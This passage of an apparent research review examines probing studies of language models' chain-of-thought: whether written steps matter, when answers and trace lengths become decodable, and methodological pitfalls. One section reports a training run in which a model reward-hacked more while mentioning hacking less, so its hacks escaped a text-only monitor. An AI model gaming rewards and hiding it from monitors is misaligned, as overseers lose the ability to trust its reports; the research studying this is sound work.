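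*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar decline in influence along shorter chains. It covers three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained for long reasoning. The experiment introduced an error into one step, removed all the steps after it, and measured the model's margin, which is how far its score for the right answer exceeded its score for the best wrong one. The loss was

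100 × (margin with clean chain − margin with error) / |margin with clean chain|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75. If it rises to 6, the loss is −50, which means the error made the model *more* confident in the right answer.

The loss was largest when the error came 70% to 85% of the way along the chain, and later errors did little damage. In grade-school arithmetic, though, the peak was at step 5 of 6, so the decline after it covers only one step. All the text after each error was also removed, so earlier errors came with larger cuts, and the effect of the error can't be separated from the effect of the missing text. The location of the peak is therefore a poor guide to traces with hundreds of steps.

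The differences between models are more informative. On a set of logic problems, the average loss was 84.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and −52.5 for Gemma-2-9B, yet Gemma got 99% of the answers right, so it evidently did not depend on the chain it wrote. On a bracket-matching task, by contrast, a probe could read nesting depth from Gemma's hidden states 82% of the time, but the model got every answer wrong when it wrote out its reasoning.

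### Shortcuts that the text leaves out

Because all of these tests start from sentences the model wrote, they can show that a written step has no influence, but they cannot detect an influence that the model didn't write down. Training can make such omissions more common.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example involving reward hacking, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Reward hacking means earning reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run of this kind, which was not part of any production model.

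During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the text might have concluded from the drop in hacking-related words that the problem was going away.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning, rather than training on the tasks alone, made the model mention hacking less. Even under that pressure, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, and one small run can't show how strong the effect would be in a larger model.

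The silent traces contain no sentence about the shortcut for a researcher to replace. Resampling might show that the rate of hacking changes after some innocent-looking step, but it would not show what the model decided there or whether it had decided earlier. To look for a decision the model did not write down, the researcher would have to examine its hidden states.

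## Probing hidden states for the coming steps and the answer

The design of a probe can greatly change what a researcher finds in a model's hidden states. Boppana and colleagues applied two probes to the same model's states on the same questions. One predicted the final answer correctly 32% of the time, and the other 88%.

### What to predict, and from which states

In the made-up problem about the numbers from 1 to 20 that are not multiples of 3, a researcher could try to predict the answer (147), an intermediate result (63), the next few words, or the choice of method. Answers are a popular target because they are easy to score, especially on multiple-choice questions, where the probe only has to pick a letter. But a probe that predicts "B" early may only be detecting the model's initial leaning toward that option, which can exist without any plan for reaching the answer.

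She also has to choose where to probe. States at the end of the prompt show what is available before any reasoning, and states along the trace show when something becomes available. Traces are hard to compare, though, because the 500th token may fall in a calculation in one trace and in a doubt in another. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, avoided this problem by using arithmetic puzzles whose worked solutions all followed one template. They could then train a separate linear probe for every token position t, layer ℓ and variable v, and date each value by

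t*(v) = min { t : max over ℓ of accuracy(t, ℓ, v) > 0.9 },

which is the first token at which the probe for some layer was right more than 90% of the time.

In free-form traces, one probe has to work at every position. The successful probe in Boppana and colleagues' study assigns a weight to the state of each token so far and predicts the answer from the weighted average. They trained it on traces cut off at random points. Their linear probe, which used one token at a time, reached 32%. They infer that the model updates its current answer at particular tokens rather than keeping it in every token's state.

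Xu and colleagues found that layers between the middle and the end worked best for predicting answers, and they report most of these results from a layer three-quarters of the way up. The last layer is rarely the best choice. Testing all 64 layers and reporting the best score slightly overstates the probe's performance, so researchers should choose the layer on separate data.

Researchers must also choose how powerful to make the probe. Dong and colleagues tried small networks with 1 to 1,024 hidden units, and accuracy stopped improving before 128. A probe with a few dozen units has little capacity to compute an answer, so its accuracy probably reflects information already in the hidden states.

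### Splitting the data and setting a baseline

A trace of 7,000 tokens supplies 7,000 hidden states that all have the same final answer. If a researcher splits the states at random, the same trace will contribute to both the training data and the test data. The probe can then learn that states from a question about drought and trees go with the answer "B", and score almost perfectly without detecting any plan. Splitting by question avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues split their data this way, but their 2.4 million training states for one model came from at most 44,000 problems, so the data were much less varied than the number of states suggests. Kudo and colleagues also kept the sums separate, so if 1 + 2 appeared in the training puzzles, it never appeared in the test puzzles.

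The easiest baseline to compute is the score from always guessing the most common label. Every value in Kudo and colleagues' puzzles is a single digit, so guessing digits at random would score 10%, but always guessing the most common digit would probably score about 18%. Before the reasoning began, the best probe for the final answer scored exactly 17.8% on five of the nine models they tested, and such a close match is unlikely unless all five probes were predicting the most common digit.

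A probe for upcoming tokens also has to beat a baseline that always predicts the most common tokens. If the five most common tokens make up 20% of the text, a baseline that always lists those five will include the right token 20% of the time.

Researchers also need to check how well the text alone predicts the target, as Jeong and colleagues did with their words-only classifier. Without this comparison, a successful probe might only be detecting the topic of the question.

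Shuffling the labels is another common control, but it can't show whether a probe reads out information already in the states or computes the answer itself. Even a probe powerful enough to solve the questions could not learn to do so from random labels. People sometimes infer too much from this control. Boppana and colleagues, for example, conclude that their pooling probe reads out existing information and doesn't compute the answer, because its accuracy fell to 28%, about chance, when they trained it on random labels. The control is better at catching leaks between the training and test data.

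Their comparison of layers supports the conclusion better. In DeepSeek-R1, the probes succeeded from about layer 20 and did much worse in earlier layers, where the states are closer to the words of the text. If the probes could compute the answers from the words, they should have succeeded there too. The argument is weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, because probes on its first few layers had some success.

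### Tele-Lens and the myopic horizon

Xu and colleagues built a probe called Tele-Lens that can predict any token in the model's vocabulary. It transforms a hidden state h and then passes the result through the model's own output matrix L:

h̃ = GeLU((h + e(δ)) · A) · B

P = softmax(h̃ · L)

δ is the number of tokens ahead to predict, from 1 to 8, and e(δ) is a learned vector that represents δ. The matrix A compresses the state to 256 numbers, GeLU (a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative numbers) makes the probe nonlinear, and B expands the result to the state's original size. Training changes e, A and B but not L. To predict the final answer, the researchers dropped e(δ) and used 20 possible answer tokens. In Qwen3-32B, each state has 5,120 numbers, so A and B together have about 2.6 million weights for each layer.

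They applied the probe to 12 tasks of three kinds:

- three generated puzzles that need explicit steps: parity, finding whether two points lie on the same loop of links, and finding the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list;
- five sets of mathematics and logic problems;
- four sets of questions that depend mostly on knowledge or reading.

GPT-4.1 wrote wrong options for the mathematics problems, so that these too had a fixed set of answers.

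The two models were Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with reinforcement learning on the same 12 tasks. The specialised model wrote about 1,300 characters of reasoning per problem, compared with about 10,600 for Qwen3-32B. Xu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on planning because its reasoning is so regular, but that bound is doubtful for larger models, which may know more of the answers before they start.

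For parity, the table gives the probability the probe assigned to the final answer after the model counted each of the last few digits. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Point in the trace | Specialised model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Highest value after that | 0.99 | 0.97 |

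After the second-to-last digit, the answer still depends on the last one. In the two strings that Xu and colleagues print, about half of the digits match the one being counted, so the last digit is about as likely to change the answer as not. But that digit is in the prompt, so a model that looked one step ahead could combine it with the count. The probe showed no sign that either model did this. On the loop puzzle, the answer likewise became decodable only once the trace had completed a path or a loop.

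Xu and colleagues counted a prediction of an upcoming token as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five. In the specialised model, accuracy was above 50% only for the next two tokens. It declined less for tokens further ahead on parity and the loop puzzle, where the traces follow a fixed pattern. Accuracy was much lower overall for Qwen3-32B.

They don't compare these figures with a baseline that predicts from token frequency alone. That baseline would be nearly flat from one token ahead to eight, because the same tokens are common at every distance, so leaving it out matters little for the decline over that range. It matters more for comparisons between tasks, since a trace that repeats "not a 7, count remains" is easy to predict from frequency alone.

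Wording is also a poor test of planning. A model that plans to subtract the multiples of 3 could word this step in dozens of ways, and random sampling partly determines which one it writes. A probe could therefore fail to predict the eighth word ahead even when the model has planned the subtraction. The parity result is better evidence of a short planning horizon, because the answer doesn't depend on the wording.

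### Early hunches and a rule for skipping the reasoning

On questions about common sense and general knowledge, Xu and colleagues could predict the final answer well above chance from the first few tokens of the trace. They call this a "gist" and argue that it comes from pattern matching, not a precise plan. Their evidence is that on almost every task, the early prediction was right less often than the answer the model gave without reasoning. Qwen3-32B answered 77.6% of common-sense questions correctly without reasoning and 82.3% with it.

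The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because a model that answers directly can use all its layers to produce a letter, while the probe reads one layer at a moment when the model is about to write something like "Okay, let's see". Some of the gap may therefore come from the probe or its position. The result does make it unlikely that the early states held the outcome of a long hidden calculation, because such an outcome should have been more accurate than a direct answer.

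The hunch can still show which questions need no written reasoning. Xu and colleagues let the model write five tokens of its trace and measured how undecided the probe was with the normalised entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 20,

where pᵢ is the probability of each of the 20 possible answer tokens. H is 0 if the probe is certain and 1 if it considers all 20 equally likely. If H fell below a threshold at any of the five tokens, they stopped the trace and had the model answer directly.

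Suppose the probe gives "B" a probability of 0.97 and "C" the other 0.03. Then H is about 0.04, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the model skips the reasoning. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, H is about 0.11, so the model reasons as usual.

| Model and threshold | Common sense | General knowledge | Graduate-level science | Parity | Average over 12 tasks | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
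| Qwen3-32B, 0.1 | 16.2% | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 2.8% | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0.2 | 28.8% | 20.2% | 3.2% | 0% | 6.2% | −0.37 |
| Specialised model, 0.1 | 40.2% | 30.4% | 7% | 0% | 13.3% | −0.47 |
| Specialised model, 0.2 | 65% | 45% | 12% | 0% | 21.6% | −1.42 |

The percentages are the shares of questions on which the rule skipped the reasoning. Skipping did little harm to accuracy. At the lower threshold, Qwen3-32B lost only about one correct answer for every hundred questions skipped. But the rule saved little reasoning text, because the skipped questions tend to have short traces. If those traces were of average length for their task, the rule would have removed less than 1% of Qwen3-32B's reasoning text. The rule also works only with a fixed list of answers, and Xu and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

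For the specialised model, entropy also predicted whether the answer was right. Averaged over the five tokens where it was lowest, it gave an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the best standard measure of confidence. Most of those tokens were near the end of the trace, which fits the finding that answers settle late.

### What the prompt already reveals

Dong and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about planning by probing only the prompt. They tried to predict six properties of the whole response from the hidden states that produce its first token. Two of the properties concern the response's length. The others are the animal that will feature in a story, the option chosen after an explanation, whether an answer will be correct, and whether the model will correctly agree or disagree with a given statement. The main experiments used four families of models with 7 or 8 billion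 parameters, none of them reasoning models.

The probes beat random guessing on every property. They also did so, by a smaller margin, on datasets they had not been trained on, such as a second collection of stories. Within a family of models, probes usually predicted better on larger models.

Hanna and Ameisen's objection applies here. The model may not use the information to produce the later word, as their story experiment suggested for the choice of animal.

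Random guessing is also a weak baseline for these properties. A story prompt that mentions a pond makes a frog more likely, and a probe could learn that link from states that encode only the pond. Similarly, a probe that predicts whether the answer will be correct may be detecting how hard the question is. The link between ponds and frogs would also hold in a second collection of stories, so the transfer between datasets doesn't rule out this explanation.

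Dong and colleagues also followed two of the properties through the response. The probes were accurate at the start, less accurate in the middle, and accurate again towards the end. The researchers suggest that a model begins with an overview, then concentrates on the next few words, and finally returns to the overall plan. But accuracy may also have dipped because they trained the probes on states from the prompt, and states from the middle of the response may store the same information differently. Probes trained on mid-response states would show whether the information had faded.

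### Answers that the text doesn't yet show

Boppana and colleagues compared hidden states with the text more directly. At each point in a trace, they predicted the final answer with the pooling probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by showing the trace so far to a monitor, another language model (Gemini-2.5-Flash). They told the monitor not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet favour an answer. They called the reasoning performative if the probe or the forced answer was well ahead of the monitor.

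The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference of 0 means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the knowledge test and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so this model's reasoning on the science questions still looked partly performative.

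Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces illustrate the contrast. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the answer was already over 90% before the trace began. On a question about Python, the probe's prediction moved towards an option that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the text and the probe's prediction both switched to another option.

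Doubts in the text were related to the probe's confidence. In 215 of 522 knowledge-test traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. The monitor found 0.020 changes of course per step in these traces and 0.045 in the others. However, Boppana and colleagues could not establish whether a written doubt comes before or after a shift in the probe's confidence. The order varied with the model, the dataset and the size of the window they searched.

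The gap between the probe and the monitor shows that the trace did not yet state an answer, but the answer may still have been easy to predict without the hidden states. DeepSeek-R1 gets most of the knowledge questions right, so another capable model could often guess its answer by solving the question itself, which the monitor was told not to do. A monitor allowed to solve the questions would be a stricter text-only baseline and would probably narrow the gap most on the easiest ones.

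A probe can be used to decide when to stop a trace whether or not the text already reveals the answer. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on the knowledge test and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the science questions it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. These savings are much larger than Xu and colleagues' because this rule can stop a trace at any point, while theirs is applied only once, after five tokens.

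### Answers that form during the reasoning

In Kudo and colleagues' puzzles, the answers were not decodable in advance. A typical puzzle is

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

and the prompt includes three solved examples that write out each step: B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6. The nine models had between 3 and 34 billion parameters and solved nearly all the puzzles.

Before the reasoning began, the best probes recovered A between 18% and 26% of the time, depending on the model. During the reasoning, they recovered it at least 93% of the time. The values usually became decodable a few tokens before the model wrote them. Some decodability is inevitable so close to the written number, as Han and colleagues' synthetic puzzle showed, so the low scores before the reasoning are more informative than the high scores during it.

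Some puzzles included a variable that the answer didn't depend on, such as C = 4 + 5. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B recovered this variable's value at most 44% of the time, even during the reasoning. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't compute values it won't need. They also replaced hidden states to test the role of the written steps, and the results were consistent with this suggestion.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, tested whether linear probes could identify which reasoning step a model was about to begin. Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including one trained to reason, solved school mathematics problems in numbered steps, and the probes read the hidden state at the token just before each "Step" heading. The probes identified step 1 with over 99% accuracy at every layer. Later steps were harder to identify in the lower layers, but accuracy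 for step 5 passed 90% at some point after layer 6.

Probes trained on one version mostly worked on the others, with accuracy above 90%. They also worked when one of the models chose its own format, with accuracy between 83% and 93% at the best layers, compared with 59% for shuffled labels. The numbering of the headings therefore can't be the whole explanation. But later steps come later in the text, so a probe could succeed by detecting how much the model has already written. A baseline that uses only the token's position would test for this, but shuffled labels don't.

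A hidden state can also indicate that step 4 comes next without indicating what step 4 will contain. Sun and colleagues came closer to testing for content by predicting whether the final answer would be right. Their classifiers had an average AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.63 when they used states from the first two or three steps. With the last step and the state just before the answer, they averaged 0.83 and reached 0.87 at the best layer. On these problems, the early states contained little information about whether the solution would succeed.

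### How much difficulty explains

Most of these results are consistent with a model holding an answer early when it can reach it in a single forward pass. On that view, the results of Boppana and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues are compatible, since both groups found early answers on knowledge questions and much later ones on problems that need several steps. Kudo and colleagues explain their differences from Cox and colleagues similarly, saying that the tasks with early answers were ones a model could solve from facts or common sense.

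Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On the same knowledge test, the average accuracy of Boppana and colleagues' best probes over the whole trace rose with model size:

| Model | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 55% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 64% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 72% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 88% |

The smaller models start with less knowledge and need more of the trace to reach an answer. Some of the differences may come from the probes, which failed on many layers of the 14B and 32B models. Boppana and colleagues could not explain why. All the reasoning models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones can probably reach more answers in one pass. So a task where the answer appeared late in Qwen3-32B may not be a good test of a late-2026 model.

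Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. In the puzzle above, B = 2 + 3 takes one easy addition, which the models do in a single pass when they reach that step of the reasoning. Yet before the reasoning began, the best probes recovered B only 29% to 67% of the time. The models evidently could have computed B by then but often hadn't, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. The solved examples in the prompt may be the reason, because they show that the model can write the sum out later. A late answer is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't have computed it earlier.

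### Measuring dependence without a probe

*Internal Planning in Language Models* reports a failed attempt to measure the planning horizon with probes. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, with no chain of thought. One task was to continue sequences that follow a formal grammar. Two-layer probes given all the hidden states from the prompt could predict the next token, but their accuracy on later tokens was low and barely changed with distance. Other probes, trained to predict the later hidden states, had similar errors at every distance.

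The paper argues that such errors are hard to compare because they depend on how much the target varies. For example, a probe predicts a constant target perfectly, even though the hidden states contain no information about it.

The researchers instead compressed the states and measured how strongly the compressed versions depend on each other. A network assigned all the states from the prompt to one of 256 codes, and another assigned the last-layer state at each later token to one of 64 codes. Both learned to preserve as much of the original states as they could, with no labels. The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed the mutual information,

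I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ].

This is 0 if the codes are independent. If each side has two equally common codes, it is about 0.28 bits when they match 80% of the time and 1 bit when they always match. The absolute values mean little because the compression discards so much, and the paper relies only on comparisons within each task.

In the grammar task, dependence on the prompt fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. The result was different when the models had to find a path from point 1 to point 2 through a network of numbered points. In the short version, a correct answer has the form 1, a, b, 2. The states from the prompt had more in common with the state that produced b than with the one that produced a. This would make sense if the model worked backwards from the goal. In a version with four intermediate points, the dependence also remained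 high for later points. The planning horizon therefore depended on what the task required, even though the models had the same design. Training a model to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

Each network of points also contained two correct paths and at least one decoy that started the same way but never reached the goal. When a model had found one correct path, the researchers checked whether the states from the prompt also carried information about the other. In the short version, the standard models' states had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the unused correct path as with a decoy. In the long version, the ratio was 1.45. These models solved 92% of the short problems and 60% of the long ones.

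The paper describes this as awareness of alternative branches. A backward search from the goal could produce the same ratios, because it would pass through both correct paths but not the decoy. The result is good evidence that the states distinguish paths that reach the goal from paths that don't, but it doesn't show that the model compared two complete routes and chose between them.

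## Probing for how long the model will reason

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reasoning models set the rough length of their trace before they write its first token. Xu and colleagues probed for length on a wider range of tasks and concluded that early hidden states rarely contain a reliable estimate of it. Both groups found cases where a probe predicted length very well, but they disagree about how to interpret these predictions.

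### Predicting length from the question

Sheng and colleagues took the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning, when the model has read the question but written nothing. They fitted a linear probe to predict the number of reasoning tokens, choosing the weights w to minimise

(squared prediction error) + α · Σ|wⱼ|.

The second term, called a Lasso penalty, pushes most of the weights to zero, which limits memorisation.

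The questions came from MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. The main experiments used QwQ-32B and four R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which were trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For all five models, predicted and actual lengths correlated above 0.8 on held-out questions, and deeper layers gave better predictions. A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.84 to 0.85. At a correlation of 0.84, the predictions account for about 71% of the variance in length.

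### Input length as a shortcut

Xu and colleagues adapted their Tele-Lens probe to predict the length of the trace, as a single number, from the trace's first few hidden states. The predictions were unreliable on most of the 12 tasks for both models. The exceptions were parity and the puzzle about the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers. On both, the model goes through the input item by item, so the trace grows in proportion to the input. The parity strings had between 5 and 100 digits, and a probe could predict length well by detecting only the number of digits.

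Suppose a model writes about 12 tokens for each digit, with some variation in wording. A probe that detects only the number of digits, and multiplies it by 12, would give these made-up results:

| Digits in the input | Probe's prediction | Actual reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 130 |
| 10 | 120 | 110 |
| 50 | 600 | 640 |
| 50 | 600 | 560 |
| 90 | 1,080 | 1,040 |
| 90 | 1,080 | 1,120 |

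The correlation is above 0.99, but a researcher can expose the shortcut by holding the input length fixed. The probe predicts 600 tokens for both 50-digit strings, so it doesn't indicate which trace will be longer. She can also fit a regression that uses only the number of digits and compare its errors with the probe's. Both are wrong by an average of 30 tokens here, so the hidden states don't improve the prediction beyond what the digit count provides.

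On the loop puzzle, the model follows links from one point until it reaches the other or returns to the start. The trace's length depends on that path, not directly on the number of links in the input. The probe did badly on this puzzle, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that its two successes came from the shortcut.

The shortcut is weaker on this puzzle but still helps somewhat, because a longer list of links allows longer paths. In half of the puzzles, the links form a single loop, and the path can be anything from one link to all but one. In the other half, they form two equal loops, and the model goes round one of them, which is half the links. If the number of links is equally likely to be any even number from 4 to 100, its correlation with the number of links the model follows should be about 0.77. Xu and colleagues show their length results as heatmaps without correlations, so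 it is hard to tell whether the probe did worse than a simple count of links would have.

Sheng and colleagues don't report an input-length baseline either. Input length is probably a weaker predictor of reasoning length on MATH, where a one-line question can need a long solution, but that needs checking.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) ran this control on Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model. They predicted the length of the model's responses to grade-school math problems from its hidden state at the end of the prompt.

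| Basis for the prediction | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| The same number for every question | 58.7 |
| Length of the question | 52.4 |
| Length and vocabulary of the question | 50.5 |
| Hidden state | 42.3 |

Length and vocabulary account for half of the hidden-state probe's improvement over a constant guess, so the probe must also detect something else. Repeated responses to the same question differed from their typical length by about 35 tokens on average, which limits the best possible score, and the probe came fairly close to that limit. These responses were all under 1,024 tokens, so the proportions could be different for long reasoning traces.

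Merzouk and colleagues also trained probes on prompts that asked a model to count up or down to a given number, which fixes the length of the response. Across three models, these probes did not beat a constant guess on ordinary questions in any of 22 attempts. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat a constant guess on the counting tasks in 10 of 18 attempts. We would expect this if the counting probes had mostly learned to detect the number in the prompt.

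The same shortcut complicates a study of models trained to follow length instructions. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, rewarded models for staying close to a requested word count and trained them to count the words in their own responses. They then predicted the length of Qwen2.5-7B's responses from its hidden states at the first and last generated tokens. At the first token, the probes failed in the early layers and began to work abruptly around layer 10, whereas at the last token they worked from about layer 2. Zhang, Du and colleagues interpret the first result as planning, which needs deeper processing, and the second as awareness of the length so far.

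The result at the last token is unsurprising, because transformers receive information about each token's position. At the first token, the probe may be detecting the requested length, if the test prompts stated one as the training prompts did. Layer 10 could then be where that number reaches the probed token. The LARFT-trained model had the highest correlation, but it also follows length requests more closely, so the requested length would predict its actual length better even if training had not changed how it represents length. A stricter test would use many responses to the same request for 500 words and check whether the probe could predict which would be longer.

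### A plan or an estimate of difficulty

Even with input length held fixed, a probe could predict trace length by detecting difficulty, since harder questions tend to get longer traces. A teacher can similarly guess which exam questions will take longest without knowing how a particular student will solve them. Sheng and colleagues combined five levels of difficulty in one test and don't report the correlation within each level.

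This may explain part of the disagreement with Xu and colleagues, who assessed each task separately. Qwen3-32B's traces averaged about 1,700 characters on grade-school mathematics and 39,000 on AIME problems. If they had combined the tasks, a probe could have scored well just by identifying the task. Differences between tasks can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Xu and colleagues also used MATH problems.

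According to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), the length of a trace follows how hard people find a problem but does not match how often the model solves it. Probes on the hidden states before generation predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did. If the model were adjusting the length to how much reasoning it needed, one might expect the longest traces on the problems it was most likely to get wrong. The results fit better with the model having learned to associate long solutions with problems that look hard.

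The early difficulty signal also doesn't seem to come from training in long reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that linear probes at the end of the prompt decoded difficulty no better from reasoning models than from the comparison models.

### What steering adds

Sheng and colleagues also tested whether changing the hidden states would change the length of the trace. For each difficulty level from 2 to 5, they took the average hidden state before reasoning and subtracted the average for level 1. The four resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99, and were larger for harder levels. Some of this similarity arises because the same average was subtracted each time, but the growth in size suggests that the levels lie roughly along a line.

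They averaged the four vectors to get r, and steered the model by replacing each hidden state h with

h′ = h + λr,

where λ ranged from −0.2 to 0.2. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | λ = −0.2 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 (5.7%) | 6,998 (33.9%) | 8,380 (40.3%) |
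| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 (15.4%) | 6,366 (50.8%) | 5,137 (50.2%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 (17.4%) | 5,881 (55.8%) | 7,274 (54.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48.4%) | 8,088 (60.6%) | 9,863 (55.9%) |

Negative steering shortened the traces of all four models, and positive steering lengthened them for all except the 14B model. When the 14B model had to write code, steering by 0.2 in either direction shortened its traces.

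The largest reductions make steering seem to give more control than it does. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, but the three distilled models scored well below that at λ = −0.2, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. QwQ-32B's result is more convincing, because its traces became 20% shorter while it still answered nearly half the questions correctly.

Steering shows that the direction can affect length, which the probe alone could not show. But Sheng and colleagues added the vector at every layer and every token, so their result doesn't establish whether the state before the first token sets the length. Testing that would require changing only that state. They also report no comparison with random vectors of the same size, so some of the effect may come from adding any large enough vector.

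The vector came from the difference between hard and easy problems, so adding it may make the model process every step as if the problem were harder. The model could then check its work more and produce a longer trace, even if it has no target length.

Sheng and colleagues suggest that steering works by changing the logit of the marker that ends the reasoning. A logit is the score that the model converts into a probability. Negative steering raised the marker's logit and positive steering lowered it, while the logits of randomly chosen tokens changed much less.

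This route could control length without the model representing a length. If a model has a 1% chance of ending its reasoning at each token, it will write about 100 more tokens on average. If the chance falls to 0.5%, the average rises to 200.

Sheng and colleagues argue that the change in the marker's logit is a result of planning and not its cause, because changing the logit directly did not reproduce the effect of steering. Doubling it hardly changed the length of the reasoning in four of the five models, and multiplying it by 0.8 left all five with almost no correct answers. However, whether multiplying a logit raises or lowers it depends on its sign. Doubling a logit of −5 gives −10, which makes the marker less likely, so adding a constant would be a fairer test.

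### Changes after the reasoning starts

*Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that the first word of a trace can greatly change its length. It studied three of the distilled models that Sheng and colleagues had used. Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer than those that began with "First" or "To", even when the researchers chose the opening word.

They then took the first 200 tokens of traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright", changed only the first token to "First", and had each model continue. On grade-school mathematics problems, the average remaining length fell from 1,461 tokens to 525 for the 1.5B model, from 1,019 to 347 for the 7B model, and from 1,348 to 666 for the Llama model. Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points, so the traces did not get shorter simply because the reasoning broke down.

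In normal use, the model computes the state that Sheng and colleagues probed before random sampling picks the opening word. If the choice of word changes the length this much, that state can't determine the length exactly. It could still predict the average length for each question, and it could influence the length by making some openings more likely than others. Steering may work partly this way. In one of Sheng and colleagues' examples, the normal trace began with "Okay" and ran to 2,253 tokens, while the steered trace began with "First" and was a few sentences long.

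Merzouk and colleagues also found that the model's length information changes as it writes. They compared a probe that predicted the remaining length at every token with a countdown from the estimate at the end of the prompt. The probe's average error was lower by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics, it was 36.6 tokens, against 44.0 for the countdown.

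In Qwen3-4B's responses, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait". The hidden state may have changed because the model now had more work to do, or the probe may have learned that a lot of text usually follows that word. Merzouk and colleagues avoid calling this a plan because they have not shown that the model uses the estimate.

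## Decoding plans in grid worlds and block puzzles

Grid worlds and block puzzles have simple, fixed rules, so a short program can find every shortest solution. A researcher can then compare these solutions with the plan she decodes and with the moves the model makes. When she decodes something plan-like from a mathematics trace, she usually can't say what the right plan would have been, because the problem may have solutions she hasn't thought of.

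Suppose a model has to move to a goal three squares to the right and one square down, with no walls in the way. There are four shortest routes, because the downward move can come first, second, third or last. If a decoder outputs "right, right, down, right", a researcher can check that the route is legal, reaches the goal and wastes no moves. If the model goes left instead, she can work out which goal locations would explain that move.

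Because the rules of a grid world are known, researchers can also add distractions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids, and in one version they added a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

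### A blurred map of the grid

The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from having no walls to being full mazes. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token per square. It reasoned at low effort and chose a single move, then received the updated grid and chose again. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest.

Before looking for a plan, Arghal and colleagues tested whether the hidden states contained a map of the grid. They read the states at three formatting tokens just before the reasoning and three just after it. Their probe took a hidden state and the coordinates of one square and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or was outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

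A small nonlinear probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly before the model began reasoning. A probe could learn some of these labels from the coordinates alone, because the outer ring of a grid is always wall (40 of the 121 squares on an 11 × 11 grid). The positions of the agent and the goal vary between grids, so the probe had to use the hidden state to locate them. It was usually off by no more than about two squares.

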